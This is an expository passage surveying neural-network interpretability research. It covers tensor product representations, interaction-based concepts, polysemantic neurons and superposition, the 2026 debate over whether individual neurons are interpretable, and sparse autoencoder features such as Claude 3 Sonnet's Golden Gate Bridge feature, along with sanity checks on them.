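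The networks' training data included the withheld pairs, so this test doesn't show that the networks can handle new combinations. Other researchers have often found that networks fail on these. For example, a network trained on text where "hedgehog" appears only as a subject often makes mistakes when the word appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may shape the vectors for familiar combinations into a regular pattern without giving the network a way to extend the pattern.

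### What the researchers supply

DISCOVER relies on people to propose the roles. This was practical here because the tasks are so well defined that a short program could solve each one perfectly. Nobody knows which roles to propose for ordinary conversation. An earlier version of the method learned the roles itself, but McCoy and colleagues avoided it because it would have mixed up the question of which features a network represents with the question of how it represents them.

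A set of roles that fits may also include details the network doesn't represent. If a network records only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both the left and the right will still fit, because it can ignore the position from the right. The researchers could have removed details until the fit got worse, but they didn't. They claim only that some tensor product representation fits, not that it is the one the network uses.

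Other theories of how vectors can store structure might fit just as well. Several combine words and roles differently, but all the major ones are special cases of the formula with a suitable $W$. This suits McCoy and colleagues, because they care about what the theories share, which is that a network multiplies fillers by roles and adds up the results.

They also address an old dispute in cognitive science. One side holds that successful neural networks make symbols unnecessary, and the other that such networks succeed only by implementing symbols exactly. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks approximate a symbol system, and cite as evidence that the edits work only 90.3 per cent of the time. This evidence is weak, because edits could also fail if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles.

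### Concepts calculated from outputs alone

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses "symbolic concepts" to mean something quite different. They define a concept as an interaction between parts of the input and calculate it from the network's outputs, rather than looking for it inside the network.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Let $v(x_T)$ be the network's score for some answer when it sees only the words in the set $T$, with neutral values in place of the others. The interaction among the words in a set $S$ is

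$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$. Suppose the score for "beginner" is 0 with every word masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand", and 2.0 with both. The interaction of "green" and "hand" is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7. This is the part of the score that appears only when both words are present, so the group describes it as an AND relation.

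The interactions always add up to the network's score, here 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.7 = 2.0. This follows from algebra. An input with $n$ parts has $2^n$ masked versions and $2^n$ interactions, and the sum is correct for any function, including an untrained network. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, present the match as one of the properties that make interactions faithful, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves it for a version that includes OR relations. However, Li and Zhang themselves warn that the formula may be just a mathematical transformation.

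The testable claim is that only a few interactions matter. Li and Zhang count an interaction if it is at least 5 per cent as strong as the strongest one, and found about 20 to 80 per input in networks that classify tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports 50 to 150 for language models. Li and Zhang also found that many interactions recur across inputs and across separately trained networks, though not in a few extreme cases. This recurrence is better evidence than the exact sum, because interactions that merely rearranged the numbers wouldn't have to recur.

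Some of the sparsity comes from the method, however. The researchers divide the score between AND and OR relations and train this division to make the interactions as sparse as possible, as *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) explains. Whether the interactions are "few" also depends on how many are possible. A shape with eight parts has only 256, so 80 would be nearly a third of them.

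Ren and colleagues prove that interactions must be sparse under three conditions: interactions among very many parts of the input have no effect, the network becomes more confident on average as it sees more of the input, and its confidence doesn't fall too much when parts are hidden. They conclude that the sparsity comes from the task, not from the network's architecture or its internal features. If so, we learn little about how the network computes its answer from finding a few strong interactions. Two networks that give the same scores by different methods have the same interactions, and no edit to their activations could show a difference between their "concepts".

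## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Under McCoy's formula, a network may spread each word and its role over every entry of a vector, so no single entry needs a meaning. Interpretation would be much simpler if each neuron stood for one thing. Many neurons in early image models seemed to do so, but researchers also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that neuron 55 in the model's layer 4e responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

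The neuron might respond to something cats and cars have in common. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers "sleekness". If the neuron represented sleekness, images generated to activate it strongly should also include snakes and ferrets. According to the introduction, researchers ran tests of this kind and found only cats and cars. Such a test can rule out sleekness, but the neuron might still represent a shared property that nobody has thought of.

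### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. For example, two neurons can carry five features if the features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon:

$$f_k=(\cos 72^\circ(k-1),\ \sin 72^\circ(k-1)),\qquad k=1,\dots,5$$

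Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have one of −0.81. To read feature $k$ from the state $h$, a later layer can calculate $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_k\cdot h-0.31)$, which removes the overlap between neighbours. These are the readings when each feature present has a strength of 1:

| Features present | Reading of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
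| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the later layer detects it correctly. When features 1 and 3 are present together, it misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in a thousand. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81 per cent of them.

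Suppose feature 2 is a cat's face and feature 3 is the front of a car. The second neuron has a value of 0.95 for the cat and 0.59 for the car, so it responds to both. Rotating the pentagon would change which features share a neuron but leave all the readings unchanged. If networks work like this, we learn nothing about cats or cars from their sharing a neuron. Labels then belong to directions, which researchers have to find first. They use sparse autoencoders to try to find them.

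A polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition, though people often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing them. For example, two features in two dimensions could lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron then responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

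The pentagon also assumes that features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most work on superposition makes this kind of assumption, and they study how correlations affect the arrangement. In the table, features 1 and 2 strengthen each other's readings when they occur together, which suggests that a network would work better if features that often occur together were neighbours. Related features could then share a neuron even in a network that uses superposition.

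### Early attempts to label every neuron

In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas gave neurons in image models compositional labels, which join simple concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For each neuron, they searched for the combination whose marked regions in a set of images best overlapped with the regions where the neuron was active. One neuron's label was roughly "water or river, but not blue". This is more precise than a one-word label, but it doesn't show whether a neuron has one meaning, since "cat or car" is also a valid label.

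Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for text. They gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages, and the explanation's score was based on how well the predictions correlated with the real values. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Only about 1.7 per cent scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half the variance.

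The figure was low partly because of the method. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and scores rose when the explained networks were trained with different activation functions. Good scores were also less reliable than they looked. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts its explanation covered and no others, and whether it affected how the network used the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described showed little or no causal effect.

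Later methods allow a neuron to have more than one meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a neuron's activations into components, groups these into "semantic modes", and revises its explanation after checking it against the neuron. Its explanations match the activations much better than ones written in a single pass.

### A V shape

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the GPT-4 project, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

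Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of looking again at the images of cats and cars. He asked himself what single thing they might show, and saw almost at once that it was a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have one. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Other examples are the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These are the kind of examples the sleekness test was meant to find, so the earlier report that only cats and cars activate the neuron appears to have been wrong.

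It is less clear that "V shape" is the right label. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, calls the neuron a detector of pointed objects and reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face. Someone who had only the word "pointed" might well have guessed that it would. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

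That revision changes what the neuron is supposed to refer to. The frog's response to small moving spots raised the same problem. A V-shape detector should respond about as strongly to a cat's face as to a pool table with an equally sharp corner. If it responds much more to the cat, the shape is only part of what it represents. Either way, cats and cars are no longer the arbitrary pair that the example was meant to show.

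Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. *Zoom In* assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the feature was not being stored. He knows of no published circuit in which later neurons do recover a feature this way. The original claim had evidence that the dog neurons carried information about cars, but not that the network used it, a gap that Harding's criteria would have exposed.

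His experiments on InceptionV1 are better evidence than either example. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them now are. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smaller ones should have mixed more unrelated things together. These results count against superposition in InceptionV1, provided that other people would also find the same neurons easy to interpret.

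### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts during training to detect things related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy" and has little in common with it.

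Explaining a neuron by a chain like this is a weaker claim than giving it a single meaning, because a chain with enough steps could connect almost any two things, including cats and cars. The only way to test this explanation is to watch the neuron during training and see whether the offshoots appear in that order. Cammarata says they do wherever he has looked.

Some neurons only appear to mix unrelated concepts. Mowshowitz quotes a case in which a neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out that a neuron may respond to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside because it detects the word, and that a standard measure of superposition would count it as combining two concepts.

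In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) found that two small models share patterns of interference between features, and used these patterns to change the behaviour of much larger models in predictable ways. Purely random mixing wouldn't carry over like this. But the patterns are counterintuitive, and Gong et al. conclude that the underlying organisation matches human intuition only weakly. Mixtures can therefore be systematic but still hard for people to interpret.

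### Counting the jobs of a neuron

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. Its neurons multiply two numbers calculated from the incoming vector $h$:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If $g\cdot h$ is 4 and $u\cdot h$ is 3, the activation is about 11.8, and if $u\cdot h$ is −3, it is about −11.8. A neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and Cammarata calls these its poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent.

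A neuron that responds to one thing at its positive pole and to something unrelated at its negative pole counts as two poles with one meaning each, rather than as one neuron with two.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on the percentages, which depend on what one treats as "one thing" and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have an unrelated function until he noticed that it often predicted "boat" as the next word. His tool had analysed only the words before the activation. In some small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

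The 90 per cent figure and the 1.7 per cent figure from 2023 measure different things, though the contrast between them drew a lot of attention. The 2023 score required an explanation to predict activations token by token. Suppose a neuron has one obvious function, but its strong activations account for only 30 per cent of its variance. A perfect description of that function, with no information about the rest of the neuron's activity, would reach a correlation of at most 0.55. The neuron would pass Cammarata's audit but fail the 2023 test. Mowshowitz also says the two figures aren't comparable.

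A newer study of GPT-2 XL removes one of the differences, because it uses the same network as in 2023. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. Better tools probably explain part of the increase, but the criterion also changed, so we can't tell how large a part.

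### Predicting a neuron from its description

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which tested the idea more systematically. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups and uses only some of the groups for each token.

This may have been a favourable choice. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary ("dense") models, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller share of its experts at a time. But Cammarata says the two kinds looked roughly similar in his audits.

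Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the weak activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts in each run of the model. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2 before, this would cut the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. This helps justify focusing on strong activations, which would otherwise look like a convenient way to leave out the difficult cases.

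However, this increase is an average. If all of it fell on one token in a hundred, the probability of the correct token would drop by a factor of about 330 on those tokens. Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on the model's capabilities as modest, which makes such an extreme case unlikely, but those rare tokens might be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron in different contexts and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They give these modes more weight than whether the texts that activate a neuron seem similar to a reader. One neuron has a main mode for "Colorado" and a rare one for "Tornado", which could be called one job because the spellings are similar or two because the meanings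 differ. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one of several tests of these descriptions, Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model a description and a passage and asked it to predict whether the neuron would fire. When the comparison passages were random text, the judge was right 95 per cent of the time. Random text makes the test easy, since a passage about the Titanic stands out more from recipes and football reports than from passages about other ships. A judge this accurate can also produce mostly false positives when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge will find 95 of the 100, but it will also pick out 4,995 passages on which the neuron doesn't fire.

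A harder test replaced the neuron's activations with simulated ones. A model used the description to guess the strength of each strong firing, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron this repaired. With $L$ for the loss, the score amounts to

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where the ceiling stands for the damage that could be restored at all. The result was 73 per cent. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 10 units and only 8 of them are restorable. The simulation then repairs 5.8 units, or 58 per cent of the full damage. This is much better than the near-absence of causal effects in the 2023 explanations, because the simulated numbers do some of the neuron's work. But it covers only strong firings, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's activations.

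New text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were vague. But this test can't show whether a description leaves out other things the neuron responds to, because text about Colorado could produce a record activation whether or not the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

None of these tests shows by itself that neurons are special. Agents might describe arbitrary mixtures of neurons equally well, since the strongest activations of almost any direction may have something in common. Tigges and colleagues included the right kind of control, random-direction baselines, in their analysis of the neurons' roles. But their abstract reports the 95 and 73 per cent figures without the matching scores for random directions, which one would need to conclude that the neurons are better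 units.

Arora, Wu and colleagues had already shown, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons can describe a model's circuits about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders can. They used this to trace circuits directly from neurons. Their work gives some independent support to the claim that researchers can trace circuits without a second network, but a circuit can contain few neurons even if each of them has several meanings.

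### Whether readable neurons explain the network

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he objected that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

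The objection is serious, because a flexible enough description can unite almost anything. One of Cammarata's neurons supposedly tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. That could be a real regularity in the training text, or a story somebody found to cover a mixed set of passages. We can check by fixing the description first, then testing it on passages it should include and similar ones it should exclude. Goodfire's prediction tests do part of this, but they use random text for comparison instead of similar passages.

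Nanda's other objection is that understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture of the network, even if every label is correct. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, and neither label would reveal the plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is a real case of a variable that depends on a combination, and a list of labeled neurons could easily leave it out.

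Other researchers were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the 2023 test of GPT-4's explanations, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. His figure is compatible with the 90 per cent, which counts neurons that somebody can label, because his is a judgement, with no stated method, about how much of the computation anybody can explain.

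Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, because each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls it "highly speculative" that this might be most of what interpretability needs. He also told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

One way to find out would be to replace many neurons at once, as Nanda and colleagues did in the modular addition network. Goodfire's 73 per cent is for replacing one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced all the neurons in a layer, the errors might cancel out, or they might add up as they do in the proofs of Gross and colleagues.

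## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and sparse autoencoders

Before Cammarata and his colleagues went back to single neurons, many researchers had given up on single neurons and were looking for meaningful directions instead. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which searches for such directions without anyone specifying in advance what they represent. Some of the results above depend on it, including the plural features in Pythia and the circles of weekdays.

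### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers, one for each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The weights $w_i$ and the threshold $b_i$ determine when feature $i$ is active. The vector $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat x$, and $c$ is a constant vector. Researchers call the $F$ directions a dictionary, and often use the word for the whole autoencoder. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

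$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero on any given token. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ prevents training from reducing this penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to compensate.

As a small example, suppose the activation is $x=(4,\ 0.3)$ and the dictionary has three features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with every $b_i=-0.5$, $c=0$ and $\lambda=1$.

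| Feature | Direction | Encoder's calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | ReLU(4 − 0.5) | 3.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | ReLU(0.3 − 0.5) | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | ReLU(−2.64 − 0.5) | 0 |

The reconstruction is (3.5, 0). Its squared error is 0.34 and the penalty is 3.5, so the loss is 3.84. A perfect reconstruction would need strengths of 4 and 0.3, giving a loss of 4.3. Training therefore favours the less accurate reconstruction with one active feature, even though it understates that feature's strength. A newer design called TopK avoids this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features for each activation.

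Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were.

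The training loss doesn't refer to concepts. After training, a person or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

### What the bridge feature does

Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Greek, Korean and Russian, and this feature had the highest average activation every time. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

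Templeton and colleagues tested how specific the feature is, meaning how reliably the bridge is present when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well the feature's label fitted about 1,000 passages, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The label fitted passages with strong activations very well, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. It was harder to measure how reliably the feature responds when the bridge comes up, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check of this. The researchers chose this feature because it is easy to describe, so we can't infer from its ratings how specific a typical feature is.

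For a fairer sample, "Scaling Monosemanticity" compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using explanations written by Claude 3 Opus. The explanations predicted the features' activations better than the neurons'. The features also weren't simply copies of individual neurons, since 82 per cent of those sampled from the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. These results seem to contradict Cammarata, but his audits suggest that neurons do much better with newer tools and a different criterion.

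Templeton and colleagues then steered Sonnet by clamping the feature, which means holding it at a fixed value $v$ whatever the text. In effect, this changes the activation $h$ to

$$h'=h+(v-f(h))\,d$$

When $v$ was set to ten times the feature's highest recorded value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had chosen the label by looking only at texts that activate the feature, so this effect in an unrelated conversation was new evidence for the label. But no ordinary text produces such a high value, so the experiment shows what the direction can make Sonnet do, which may differ from what the direction does at normal values.

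Other features allowed more precise tests than the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. One responds to errors in computer code, and is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced a false error message. When they clamped it to a negative value on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output that the corrected code would have given. Another feature responds to functions that add. Clamping it while Sonnet read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 changed Sonnet's answer from 2 to 3.

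The researchers also switched features off in ordinary runs. When Sonnet was given the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", its preference for "sad" over "happy" depended most on one feature for wanting to be alone and another for sadness. This is better evidence than clamping of how the model normally uses its features, because it doesn't involve exaggerated values.

### What the label adds to the vector

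Sonnet computes with the direction $d$ and does not use the label "Golden Gate Bridge". We could replace the label with a serial number without changing any output, as Wentworth said of the nodes called "rain" and "sprinkler".

The label lets us predict how the feature will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. A Greek sentence about the bridge should activate it, and one about a wedding shouldn't. We can use the vector and its encoder to calculate the feature's value for either sentence, but only after running the network, and we can't tell from them which value would be a mistake. In this report's terms, the vector gives the abstraction's realisation, and the label is a hypothesis about its reference.

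The proposed meaning is still imprecise. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations on other landmarks. In Sonnet, the strength of the feature may represent confidence, the feature may cover related ideas, or the label may be slightly wrong. They also mention interference between features and flaws in the dictionary. The weak activations are errors if the feature stands for the bridge alone, but correct if it stands for "famous sights in San Francisco, especially the bridge".

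We also can't assume that the feature is the only place where Sonnet represents the bridge. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Sonnet may represent the rest with combinations of features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is and how big the dictionary is. The researchers estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working features. Similarly, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the next and eleven in the largest, although Sonnet is the same model each time.

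### Features in untrained networks

If dictionary features describe what a network has learned, an untrained network should give worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained token vectors in one version and randomising them too in another. They also tested the models' original weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector each time a token occurred, which breaks the link between tokens and activations.

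For each dictionary, a language model described 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, as they had in an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer.

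Random networks may get good scores because they preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose each input is a sparse sum of vectors, $x=\sum_j a_jv_j$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=\sum_j a_j\,(Wv_j)$$

The directions change but the coefficients don't, so the result is still a sparse sum. A dictionary can therefore recover a feature for each common word. Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that these single-word features are the easiest to describe. The description "active on the word 'nature'" predicts the activations almost perfectly, which raises the average score without showing that the network has learned anything.

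Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but not in those of the randomised models. Heap and colleagues accept that dictionaries may capture more in trained networks, and object only to treating high average scores as proof. The evidence for the bridge feature is stronger than a high average score, since random weights would be unlikely to give Greek and Korean sentences about the bridge a common direction.

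### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the dictionary instead of the network. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each example was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each of four current types of autoencoder exactly 3,200 dictionary entries.

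When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all for very common features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its entries are wrong.

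For real activations, nobody knows the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained dictionaries with three partly random ones:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions $d_i$ are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights $w_i$ are random and never change, so each feature responds to a random pattern. The thresholds and the directions $d_i$ still learn.
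- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They used three main tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to predict which passages activate it. Half the passages are random text, which makes the test easy, as in Goodfire's tests of neurons. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". This should change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

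In their summary, the partly random dictionaries score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores are 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the last two come from different baselines. These are the average results for one type of autoencoder in the middle of Gemma-2-2b:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
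|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained dictionary on everything. The frozen decoder comes close on one-feature probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Across all the models and layers in the study, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-feature probing and editing.

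The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its directions can move partway toward real features. Suppose a direction $d$ starts out perpendicular to some real feature $v$. The restriction lets it move to $0.8d+0.6v$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $v$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any of the restricted directions can match an arbitrary feature exactly, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit.

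Another objection is that features could be meaningful in groups even if individual ones aren't. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer features one at a time. They add that when a probe can use five features, the best baselines score only 3 to 8 per cent lower than the trained dictionaries. But in the table, this means the probe misclassifies 20 texts in 100 with the best baseline and 15 with the trained dictionary, which isn't negligible.

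Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders, and that criticism is convincing. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will fit almost any category by chance. The editing test also uses a trained search to choose which values to copy, and a similar search found apparent matches even in an untrained copy of Alpaca.

### Another seed or another size

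If the features belong to the network, retraining the dictionary should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features one-to-one across the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

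In Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of 131,000 features were shared, and in Pythia-160m, 42 per cent of about 33,000 were. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones.

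Part of this instability comes from the method. The older ReLU design, which Templeton and colleagues used for Sonnet, gives more consistent features than TopK, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that smaller ReLU dictionaries shared more than 90 per cent of their features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Barez and colleagues note that common, clear features tend to be stable and that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent than single features. A second dictionary for Sonnet might therefore also have a bridge feature, but with a different boundary between the bridge and its neighbours.

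The size of the dictionary also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse carried information the smaller dictionary already had in another form. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

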